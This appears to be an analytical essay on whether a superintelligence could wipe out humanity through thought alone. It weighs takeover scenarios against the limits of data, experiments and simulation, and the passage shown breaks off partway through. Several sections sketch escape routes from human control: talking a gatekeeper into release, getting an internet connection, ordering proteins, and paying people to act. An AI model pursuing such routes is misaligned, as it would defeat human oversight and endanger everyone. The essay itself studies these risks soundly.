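# Could a superintelligence kill every human by intelligence alone?

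## What does "by intelligence alone" mean?

Researchers and writers have long disagreed about how much an artificial intelligence (AI) could do by thinking. Some hold that a machine far beyond human ability could kill every person on Earth even if it started with little more than a computer and a way to communicate. Critics answer that a plan to destroy humanity would also need experimental results, raw materials, machinery and time, which thought does not produce. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer from September, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. It lists gaining access to real-world systems among the things an AI would first have to get better at, though it also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The dispute is therefore about machines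 that nobody is known to have built. Whether such a machine would want to kill anyone is a separate question, and this section assumes for the sake of argument that it would.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion. Some writers set the bar higher, including Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They wrote of systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggest that so large a gap might arise because a machine could go without sleep, copy itself, share experiences among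 the copies and reason better as well as faster. A transistor switches billions of times a second, while the fastest neuron fires about a hundred times. They therefore estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it took a thousand transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike. This is an estimate of what present hardware permits, not a prediction of how fast any particular AI will reason.

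Empirical research means learning about the world through new observations and experiments. Reasoning from existing data does not count, however much it reveals.

Writers on the subject also discuss two different disasters, defeat and extinction. Defeat is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without survivors. Extinction is the death of every human being, including isolated groups. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity in the sense that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Only the killing would be extinction, so an argument that defeat is possible does not by itself establish that extinction is possible.

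### What the machine can reach

How plausible the claim looks depends heavily on what the AI can touch when it begins. Five levels of access cover the range:

1. **Nothing outside its computer.** A program runs in a locked room with no network and no screen, and nobody ever reads its results.
2. **Conversation with people.** In 2002 Yudkowsky staged a role-play in which an "AI" had two hours of text chat to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. As The Spectator recounts, at least two gatekeepers did so, despite a warning that the AI was dangerous and although it had nothing of value to offer. A person played the AI and nothing dangerous sat in the box, so the game is weak evidence about real machines, but it shows what this level of access looks like.
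3. **The internet.** Karnofsky's AIs have no bodies and can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.
4. **A laboratory that runs its requests.** Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superhuman AI in charge of a biology laboratory in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their supplement.
5. **Industry it runs itself.** Karnofsky describes an "AI headquarters", a property where AIs operate their own servers and factories and build robots and military equipment.

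At level 1 the claim is false. No signal leaves the sealed machine, so what it computes makes no difference to the world outside. A real computer does give off heat and radio noise, and a clever enough program might conceivably signal through such leaks, but then it would have an output and would not be at level 1. An AI whose answers somebody reads is not at level 1 either. Level 1 is a limiting case, because people rarely build an AI without intending to use its output. It shows that every route to harm runs through some physical channel, and that anyone who makes the claim should say which.

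The phrase "by intelligence alone" no longer applies at level 5, where the AI already controls factories and robots. Such an AI has the resources of a state, so if it killed every human, that would show little about what intelligence can do by itself.

The real dispute is therefore over levels 2 to 4, and much of it is about whether an AI could climb from one level to the next. An AI that can only talk might persuade someone to connect it to the internet, and an AI on the internet might earn money and hire a laboratory. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *against intelligence* argued for such climbing from level 3, saying that a superintelligence with an internet connection could find unknown software flaws, break into whatever it liked, and hold millions of persuasive phone calls at once. The essay's author replied that defences grow along with attacks, that mass calling stopped working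 because everyone tried it, and that by the time a superintelligence exists it will face equally capable filters. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the defenders' machines stay roughly as capable as the attacker's, and that assumption would fail if a single system got far ahead.

### No research, no resources

Taken literally, "without empirical research" means that the machine has no data at all and deduces the world from logic. Nobody in this dispute seems to defend that. Yudkowsky's boldest statement, quoted by a reader at the newsletter Understanding AI, is that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. Even this claim gives the machine some data, though very little. The sceptical essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects to the passage, arguing that inferences "have to come from somewhere"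 and that intelligence skips steps only by reusing knowledge gained elsewhere.

The other meaning lets the machine use everything humanity has recorded, from journals to databases, and rules out only new experiments. Its defenders tend to call this version plausible rather than certain. Some participants in online debates ask whether thousands of the best scientists would really fail if they had perfect memories and a billion years to think, but almost no new experiments and limited computing power for simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim that is much easier to defend, which is that a superintelligence would need few new experiments. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they concede that even a civilisation of brilliant and very fast minds "must occasionally wait for experimental results to come back". They argue that existing observations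 often contain the answer already, and that waiting for the remaining tests would not hinder a superintelligence much.

An AI that had no physical resources at the start might acquire some later, but one that never had any could not kill anyone, since killing people means moving matter, and that takes energy. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues from the conservation of energy that a machine, however intelligent, needs equipment to draw energy from natural sources. People who believe a superintelligence could kill everyone accept this. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, and a commenter at Understanding AI supposes that an AI would get its way by "paying or persuading people to be its hands". Even an AI said to start with no physical resources would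 have a computer, electricity and a staff who keep both running, all provided by humans.

Serious proponents argue, roughly, that an AI could kill everyone even if it started with no laboratory or factory of its own. They think it could start with humanity's records and either conversation or an internet connection, get whatever else it needed, and run few experiments along the way.

### Mail-order proteins and "thinkism"

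An early version came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, which worried about what the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises Good's 1965 proposal that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would keep finding improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

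The institute's web page "Why Work Toward the Singularity" described a possible scenario. A smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours. After a few more hours it has learned to design artificial proteins (proteins are the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells), and it emails rush orders to a dozen commercial laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the products, and somebody mixes them. They assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced devices. The AI in this story starts at level 3 and reaches level 4 by buying laboratory products. It runs no laboratory experiments before placing the orders, so its designs have to work the first time.

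The page's title suggests a hope more than a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a similar story appears in a discussion of danger. He reckoned on about a week from start to finish. He also stressed that this was only what he could think of himself, and that a mind running a million times faster than ours would have more than 19,000 years of subjective time in that week to find something better. (His 2022 version, with microscopic machines that copy themselves, is the one that *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* disputes.)

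In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quoted the institute's scenario in order to reject it. He accepted that people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves, but wrote that if one appeared on 12 February 2045, "not much" would happen the next day. The institute had remarked that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties given a few hundred years to think. Kelly took this as a confession of the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, which he named "thinkism" and called a "confusion between intelligence and work". In his view, intelligence can produce hypotheses and designs, but finding out which are right takes experiments, prototypes and failures, and a mind that skips this work will have "thoughts but not results".

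Kelly gave three main examples, which he runs together although they make somewhat different points. The first is that no one can learn how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary observations, and gathering them takes months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. The second is that no AI could review every past fission experiment and produce a working fusion reactor in a day, because it would still have to get from theory to a machine that runs. The third is that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would discover nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a very large machine that people have to build.

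When Kelly restated the argument in 2017, he added that a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body, and people would still have to check simpler models against real processes, at the speed those processes happen. In the same article, he denied that "smarter than humans" has any clear meaning, since intelligence has many dimensions. That claim would rule out the idea of superintelligence from the start, but the case against thinkism does not rely on it. He also admitted that he might be wrong, and put the chance of "some kind of AI singularity" above zero.

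Kelly's claim was narrower than the question here. He argued against instant results, within a "minute, hour, day or year", and he expected AI to speed up science. An AI that needed twenty years would not contradict his essay. His main examples are also cures, which need long trials in large part because they must work without harming the patient. An attacker does not have that constraint. Yudkowsky and Soares have since answered him on the pace of research, arguing that better thinking reduces the number of tests. Production also came up early in the dispute, in "Whither Manufacturing?", a piece by the economist Robin Hanson from his late 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky.

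### The sceptical argument, step by step

Kelly did not list the premises of his argument. The version below does, combines the argument with later objections, and applies it to extinction instead of immortality.

1. Killing everyone would take new technology, and new technology needs facts that nobody has yet recorded.
2. Calculation, including simulation, cannot supply those facts.
3. Experiments can supply them, but experiments take time, and faster thinking does not shorten it.
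4. The AI must also obtain matter and labour, to build what it has designed and to keep itself running.
5. Extinction is a demanding goal, because a plan that kills almost everyone has failed.

Therefore an AI that begins at levels 2 to 4 could not kill everyone by intelligence alone. The two camps largely agree that these are the points in dispute. *We'd Lose*, the supplement to the sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says the book answers objections including that an AI is stuck inside a computer, that it cannot break the laws of physics, and that it would take a long time to develop a decisive technology.

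Premise 1 depends on how much people have missed in the existing record. It also assumes that the attacker needs an invention, which Karnofsky would dispute. He calculated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and he thought that many copies, each with only human-level skill, could overpower civilisation if they acted together. However, his argument relies on the number of copies rather than superior intelligence, and it concludes that humanity would be defeated, not that everyone would die.

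We can test premise 2 by checking whether simulations predict what laboratories later measure, and whether most computer-made designs work on the first try. If both are true, calculation can replace much of the research that Kelly thought was essential.

A commenter on *against intelligence* compared the arithmetic behind premise 3 to Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up computer programs. If nine-tenths of a project's time is spent thinking and one-tenth is spent waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thought makes the project at most ten times faster. If waiting takes half of the time, the gain is at most twofold. People disagree about how large the waiting share is. The same commenter observed that believers in rapid progress accuse everyone else of overestimating that share because everyone else underestimates what really effective thinking can do.

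This part of the argument fails if any of these three premises is false. If the records already hold the answer, or calculation can fill the gap, it does not matter how slow experiments are. Premise 4 is independent of these three, because someone still has to make the object even if the design is perfect. At the beginning, the AI has to buy, steal or talk its way to materials and helpers. At the end, if it wants to outlast its victims, it has to do without the people who ran the mines and power stations. Premise 5 raises the standard for all the earlier steps, because a weapon good enough to win a war may still leave survivors on an island.

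The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that somebody would notice the slow experiments and large purchases, understand them and be able to stop them. Otherwise, the premises could all be true and the experiments and purchases would only delay the AI.

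## How much can a mind learn from data that already exist?

The sceptical argument assumes that killing everyone would require facts that nobody has yet recorded. That assumption looks weaker if people have overlooked most of what their existing records contain. Yudkowsky's 2008 parable *That Alien Message* makes the boldest case that people have overlooked this much.

### The message in the stars

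The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Only at Earth do the changes arrive at regular intervals. People record brighter and dimmer as binary digits, and the changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits.

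Researchers soon notice that the digits repeat with small changes, as neighbouring parts of a picture do. After years of analysis, they are left with two theories. The picture is either a projection of five-dimensional objects or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second picture begins to arrive, and its first 128 digits fit the projection theory better. From the third picture the researchers learn how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth their theory predicts nearly everything.

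Then the reader learns that the humans stand for the AI. They live inside a simulation on an alien computer, and the aliens are slow and not very bright. The humans talk their way onto the aliens' internet and have proteins made by mail order, and the proteins assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky concludes that people waste nearly all the information in what they observe, and that even Einstein fell immensely short of using it well. He then makes his remark about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that a superintelligence watching through a webcam might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

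The story's plot supports a weaker claim than its moral. In ten years of thought, the best minds on the planet could not decide between the two theories, and then about two minutes of new data settled the question. The humans also read the aliens' physics papers before they design anything, so they rely on experiments that somebody else ran. The story makes it plausible that a faster and better mind would get much more out of other people's results than those people did, which is much less than learning physics from a webcam.

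### What thirty bits can do

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and on average it cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose one of a billion equally likely hypotheses is true. Thirty perfectly chosen bits are enough to find it, because halving a billion thirty times leaves about one. A learner that ruled out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each observation would need about 72 observations. That learner has lower sample efficiency, which means it gets less out of each piece of data.

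A bit of data helps identify the laws of physics only if it depends on them. A one-megabyte photograph contains eight million bits, but that count alone doesn't show that three frames of film would be enough. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name and wrote a long reply to the apple passage in 2023, points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records no more useful information than a cheap toy camera. *That Alien Message* also concedes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version.

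A conclusion that depends on the world only through some data cannot contain more information about the world than the data do. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Reasoning may reveal a pattern in the data that nobody had noticed, but it cannot supply information that the data lack. If a fair coin landed out of sight and left no trace, a superintelligence would guess the result correctly half the time, however long it reasoned.

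The theorem leaves one case in which a mind needs very little data, which is when its initial assumptions about which worlds are likely happen to be right. Much of the argument about the apple is over whether a preference for simple laws could reduce the need for data this much.

### Three frames of an apple

If the apple's heights in the three frames are y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the time between frames is t, the heights give a single acceleration, (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)/t². Determining this acceleration along with the starting height and starting speed takes all three measurements, so checking whether the acceleration is constant would take at least a fourth frame.

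A longer film would not help much. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, which is about 6,370 kilometres below the apple. When the apple falls one metre, gravity strengthens by about 3 parts in 10 million. By the end of the fall, the apple is about 50 nanometres ahead of where it would be under a constant force. If the metre fills 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, about 20,000 times that difference. The film therefore looks the same whether the force is constant or follows an inverse-square law, and the difference between Newton's gravity and Einstein's is smaller still.

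titotal adds that such a film might even count against Newton. Two apples dropped side by side fall in the same direction at the same rate, and they do not visibly move towards each other. The pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. To arrive at the idea that masses attract, the machine would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lies somewhere off screen. It could explain the film more cheaply by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground simply pulls on things. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory with a heavy ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts, and nobody does that by accident.

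At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the pictures of an apple and of grass he had asked readers to study were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that inferred general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they depicted.

Yudkowsky's claim is partly defensible because he wrote only that the theory would be a hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. titotal anticipated this reading and gave it little credit, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. This weaker claim may well be true. Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein used it, and a mind that explored all of mathematics would probably find the theory too. But the theory would be one of very many candidates, and the machine could not rely on it without observations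 that single it out.

Some of titotal's readers defended the bolder claim by appealing to simplicity. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. These readers argued that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because anything that spreads out evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance. They added that general relativity takes one short equation in the mathematics of curved space, so a mind fluent in that mathematics might judge it at least as simple as Newton's theory. However, three frames give no sign that the force varies with distance, and a constant force is simpler than either theory. Einstein's theory also looks natural mainly to someone who already knows the facts about light and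 electricity that led him to it. The reader who took the simplicity argument furthest declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

Others said that the light in the picture matters more than the fall. Shadows and the bending of light in drops of water reveal something about optics. But an ordinary camera reduces light to three broad bands of colour, and nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from three numbers.

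A more technical objection concerns the assumptions that connect physical laws to camera pixels. To predict the pixel values, a hypothesis must describe the laws of physics and also a planet, an apple, a lens and the code that turns light into a file. One reader guessed that the laws would fit into a kilobyte and that the connecting assumptions might take a megabyte. Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis a higher starting probability if its total description is shorter. If a false law takes 5 more bits to state than the true one but makes the connecting part 10 bits shorter, the false law starts out 32 times as probable. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour the wrong physics until there are enough data to correct it. The same reader thought that a few megabytes of images could be enough, or a gigabyte of film at most. Nobody in the exchange did the calculation, and no real computer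 could carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that requires unlimited computing power.

Based on this exchange, the claim about three frames of a falling apple is either too weak to matter or probably false. Yudkowsky's broader point still holds, because people do overlook things in their data, but we can learn little from the apple example about how much they overlook.

### Laws and particular facts

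An AI with an internet connection doesn't need to deduce general relativity, because it can look it up. The follow-up to the apple essay makes this point and adds that Wikipedia covers all the laws of physics that matter in everyday life. Physicists have published the laws that govern ordinary matter, and because general laws hold everywhere, one person's measurement serves everybody. Working out the consequences of those laws still takes a great deal of computing.

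General laws are not enough to establish particular facts. Quantum mechanics describes how pure silicon behaves, but somebody has to examine a given block of silicon to learn which impurities it contains and how warm it is.

The follow-up illustrates this with an employee of an AI company who has set a password of up to ten characters to keep an AI off the internet, and who spends a week chatting with the AI. The AI then has a month to study the chat, and one guess. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are 36¹⁰ passwords of ten characters, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so the AI needs about 52 bits of information to identify the right one. The chat log contains many times that, but if the employee picked the characters at random, none of it is about the password, and the AI's chance of guessing correctly is one in 3.7 quadrillion however intelligent it is.

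People seldom choose passwords at random, so the AI can do better than a random guess. Leaked lists of passwords show what people tend to pick, and the AI can infer the employee's native language and probably their age from the chat. Suppose all this narrowed the field to a million equally likely candidates. The AI would have gained about 32 bits, but its single guess would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. To do better, it would have to work out from the employee's replies how that employee chooses passwords, and the replies also depend on unrelated events, such as whether the boss shouted that morning or a car alarm went off in the night.

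In a variant, the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents adopted the cat from a stranger who had already named it, so the password depends on the taste of someone they met once, twenty years ago. The chat log has almost no connection with that person. The AI has only one guess, though a list of popular cat names would give it a fair chance if it had a hundred.

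Both puzzles rule out asking for the answer. An AI that can hold a conversation can bring up pets, and plenty of people would tell it the name. Their answer would be a new observation, and an easy one to get. An AI might also avoid needing the fact, for example by finding a way onto the internet that has no password. But if its plan depends on an unrecorded fact, it cannot count on getting that fact right by thought alone.

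A plan to kill everyone would run into many facts of this kind, such as whether a certain supplier checks its orders, or whether a cleaner at the laboratory will become suspicious and call a journalist. No archive contains these facts, and some of them are not settled until the plan is carried out. The AI would have to find out, choose a plan that works either way, or take the risk.

### Skills that nobody has written down

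Skills raise a similar difficulty. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AIs in a datacentre could not quickly make themselves superhuman at everything else, even if they automated AI research, because most skills take practice and the data an AI would need to practise them are missing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects isolated AIs to keep improving on their own tests without getting much better at the skills those tests are meant to measure.

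Reed argues that even if future AIs can learn more from less data, vast improvements in sample efficiency "get you nowhere if the sum of relevant data is 0". His main exception is programming, because the internet contains actual programs as well as discussion of programming. For most other work, it offers descriptions and advice. Learning from those, he writes, is like training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. There is no public move-by-move archive of successful negotiations with the Houthis, and no public archive of knife fights.

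Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. His first reason is that the AIs could not tell whether they were improving. On SWE-bench, a test in which AIs repair real software, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accepted. His second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some data don't exist until people act. Nobody can look up what millions of customers will do with a product they have never seen. He compares the AI's position to his own when he plays Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He plans for weeks, but finds his plans useless about five minutes into the game.

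The chess comparison weakens his argument, though. AlphaZero was given the rules and learned by playing against itself, without human games or commentary. A system can generate all the data it needs this way if the rules are known exactly and take little computation to run. Missing records are a serious obstacle in war or commerce, where the outcome depends on what other people decide to do. Much of the disagreement about chemistry and biology is over whether they are more like chess or more like war and commerce.

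Reed also moves between claiming that AI companies lack the data and claiming that the data do not exist. He is fairly confident that no AI company has records that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Yet he also mentions that Ukraine is already bargaining with its data, so at least some useful records exist and belong to somebody else. Most of the world's data are also missing from AI training sets. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, from OpenMined, an organisation that works on access to private data, puts the training sets of leading models at hundreds of terabytes and the world's digitised data at an estimated 180 zettabytes, hundreds of millions of times as much. A lot of that must be duplicates, security footage and other material of little use. Even so, an AI that could buy, borrow or steal private records would know far more than one that had read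 only the public internet.

### Learning on the job

The best answer to Reed is that an AI, like a person, doesn't need to have all its skills before it starts work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point about robots in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with very little training, so he thinks robotics mainly lacks a better way of learning, not hardware or data. If so, Reed's missing archives matter less than Reed thinks, because humans manage without them.

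Patel expects the largest gains to come from continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as it works. Many copies of an AI would do different jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a shared model. He calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him arguing that this could happen without further improvement in algorithms. Mowshowitz added that continual learning was not yet solved. Patel thought in December 2025 that matching humans at it might take another five to ten years, and that the returns would diminish because the thousandth AI consultant learns fewer new things than the first.

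A reader who replied to Patel's essay argued that AIs could outpace people even if each AI learned inefficiently. If an AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a human to master a job, 10,000 copies working at once and pooling their experience would still master it ten times as fast as one person.

Reed is not convinced by continual learning. He asks how AIs in a sealed datacentre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied supply of real problems to try it on. This is a fair question about a sealed datacentre, but AI companies make money by releasing their systems, and each release brings in real problems. Reed also says that superintelligence is possible and will come through use in the real world. His argument therefore counts against an AI that becomes all-powerful in private and then surprises everyone, but much less against one that has spent years working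 in banks, laboratories and government offices.

The reader who proposed pooling experience also said that AIs could not learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. An attempt to kill everyone would be even harder to practise. During ordinary work, an AI could practise parts of it, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, but it could not rehearse how billions of people and their governments would react once they realised what was happening. It would have to handle that reaction correctly the first time, though humanity would also be facing the situation for the first time.

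## Can calculation replace laboratory tests?

An AI that lacks a fact can sometimes calculate it. Textbooks contain the equations that govern ordinary matter, so in principle a machine could work out how a new material or molecule will behave before anyone makes it. If it could do this reliably, the second premise of the sceptical argument would be false. But the equations are much easier to write down than to solve. The follow-up to the apple essay shows this with a single property of crystals.

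### Twenty-eight electrons

The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in atoms, molecules and solids. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of the others. A physicist therefore cannot solve the equation for one electron at a time.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. If a physicist divides the space around them into a coarse grid with 10 points in each dimension, each electron can be at any of 1,000 points. The wavefunction then needs a number for each of the 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, possible arrangements, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers repeat, but removing the repeats still leaves at least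 10⁵⁴, thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth. One more electron would make the full list a thousand times longer.

A real grain of salt follows the equation without anyone storing this list, so measuring the grain can reveal something that no ordinary computer could calculate exactly. Quantum computers might eventually avoid some of the storage and computation, but they speed up only certain kinds of calculation.

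Physicists therefore use approximations, most often density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point. In the salt example, this takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. DFT would give the exact energy if physicists knew the formula for the part that comes from electrons avoiding each other. Nobody knows this formula, called the exchange–correlation functional, so physicists have to guess at it.

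### What accuracy costs

Electrons in a semiconductor or an insulator cannot have energies within a certain range. The width of this range is the band gap, which physicists measure in electronvolts (eV). It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The follow-up essay discusses how long a computer would take to predict the band gap of any new crystal to within 1% from its structure and chemical make-up.

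It compares two approximations. The local density approximation (LDA) is a simple form of DFT that treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. It is fast, but it often gives half the true band gap or less. GW calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, accounting for how the other electrons respond. It is much more accurate, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the cube for LDA.

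The essay supposes that a 128-core supercomputer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and it ignores other differences between the methods:

| Electrons | LDA (cost grows as N³) | GW (cost grows as N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The time a GW calculation takes grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

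Even after all this effort, the calculated values contain errors. In a 2006 comparison that the essay reproduces, the best form of GW missed the band gap of calcium oxide by 7%, diamond by 8% and zinc oxide by 11%. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (2025). They hoped to apply several versions of GW to 472 materials, but the larger crystals needed too much computation. After several million processor-hours, they had results from the most accurate version for 101 materials, with an average error of about 0.3 eV. For comparison, silicon's band gap is about 1.1 eV.

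The essay's conclusion that nobody can guarantee 1% accuracy therefore still holds. But published measurements don't meet that standard either. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, found more than one published measurement for 249 materials, and the values for a material typically differed by about 0.1 eV, roughly 5% of a typical gap in their data. Samples differ in purity, and laboratories work under different conditions. When a calculation disagrees with a measurement, the measurement may be wrong, and Großmann and colleagues report that their best method was accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements.

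### Teaching a network the missing formula

The essay argues that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. Such a limit no doubt exists, but nobody has shown what it is. One reader asked whether physicists left alone for a century would really still be using GW. When the essay came out in 2023, several of its author's colleagues doubted that machine learning would make such calculations much more accurate, but it has since done so for small molecules.

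In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that takes the place of the unknown formula in DFT. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences. Most came from wavefunction calculations on small molecules, a method that is very accurate but far too slow for large molecules. Chemists measure such energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) and regard an error below about 1 as good enough to predict the results of experiments. On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best of the more computationally demanding functionals tested and 8.4 for a common, less demanding one. Skala needs about as much computation as the less demanding functionals.

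An error of a few kilocalories per mole matters because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. At room temperature, an error of E kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about e^(E/0.59). On one set of barriers, Skala's average error was 1.75 kcal/mol, a factor of about 19. The fast functional's average error was 7.84 kcal/mol, a factor of more than half a million. Skala removes most of the error, but a chemist relying on it might still expect a reaction to take an hour when it takes most of a day.

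Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that the current version of Skala was trained on 2.5 times as much data as the first public version and is substantially more accurate. Computers produced most of the new data, so the improvement did not depend on new laboratory work. In this respect the chemistry of small molecules resembles chess, where a program can generate its own training data from the rules. An AI with enough computing power could presumably go further in the same way.

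The resemblance weakens as the chemistry gets harder. The 55 problem sets exclude transition metals, such as iron and copper, and Skala's training included only minimal data on them. In some materials, the electrons affect one another so strongly that the reference calculations also become unreliable or require too much computation. Luise and colleagues write that producing enough accurate data for such systems will take new scientific and computational advances. A superintelligence might make those advances, but training a larger network on the existing data would not be enough.

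Skala has also been tested on crystals, although its training data contained only molecules and single atoms. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which were obtained without retraining. For 15 materials, Skala's average band-gap error was 0.43 eV in the more accurate set-up, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA and 0.44 eV for a popular functional that needs more computation. Skala and the popular functional are so close that the choice of published value for boron arsenide determines which has the lower error. The band-gap result is impressive for a network trained without any solids, but in another test Skala underestimated the size of all ten crystals.

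These two results are connected because the researchers calculated the band gaps from measured crystal structures. If they had used Skala's own slightly shrunken structures, the structural errors would have affected the band gaps too. Großmann and colleagues also started from measured structures. An AI can look up the structure of a known crystal, but if nobody has made the crystal, it would have to predict the structure first and base every later calculation on that prediction.

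### Good enough to choose what to test

Researchers can also use existing measurements to correct fast calculations directly. Carvalho and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how far a DFT band gap would be from the measured one, using 752 materials and holding back a fifth for testing. Adding the predicted correction roughly halved the average error of the DFT calculations, to 0.47 eV. On a separate set of materials, the corrected calculations had an error of 0.48 eV for those the network had not trained on. GW calculations, which take at least a thousand times as much computation, had an error of 0.28 eV across the whole set.

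The network's predictions got worse when the researchers added thousands of less reliable records. A superintelligence might be much better at recognising bad records, since it could compare the original articles and notice which samples were impure. That gain would come from intelligence alone, though it would depend on the articles giving enough detail.

An average error of half an electronvolt is too large for choosing solar cell materials, because the best ones for simple cells have band gaps between about 1.0 and 1.5 eV. Carvalho and colleagues had 73 materials with measured gaps in that range, and their corrected calculations placed only 31 of them inside it. An engineer who relied on the calculations would have rejected more than half of the good candidates.

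Rough calculations are still useful to an engineer who has thousands of candidates and needs only a few good ones. Engineers usually discard most candidates with a rough calculation, examine the rest with a better one, and then make and test the handful that remain. If each of two rounds removes 90%, a list of 1,000 shrinks to 10. Calculation has then replaced 990 laboratory tests, but it has not shown which of the last 10 will work. An AI that could run ten tests would be in a strong position, but one whose plan allowed no tests would have to choose from the 10 without knowing whether its choice works.

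### Atoms in motion

The calculations described so far treat atoms as still. To find out how a protein folds or whether a tiny machine would run, an AI would have to simulate movement. The standard method calculates the force on every atom, works out where each atom will be a very short time later, and repeats.

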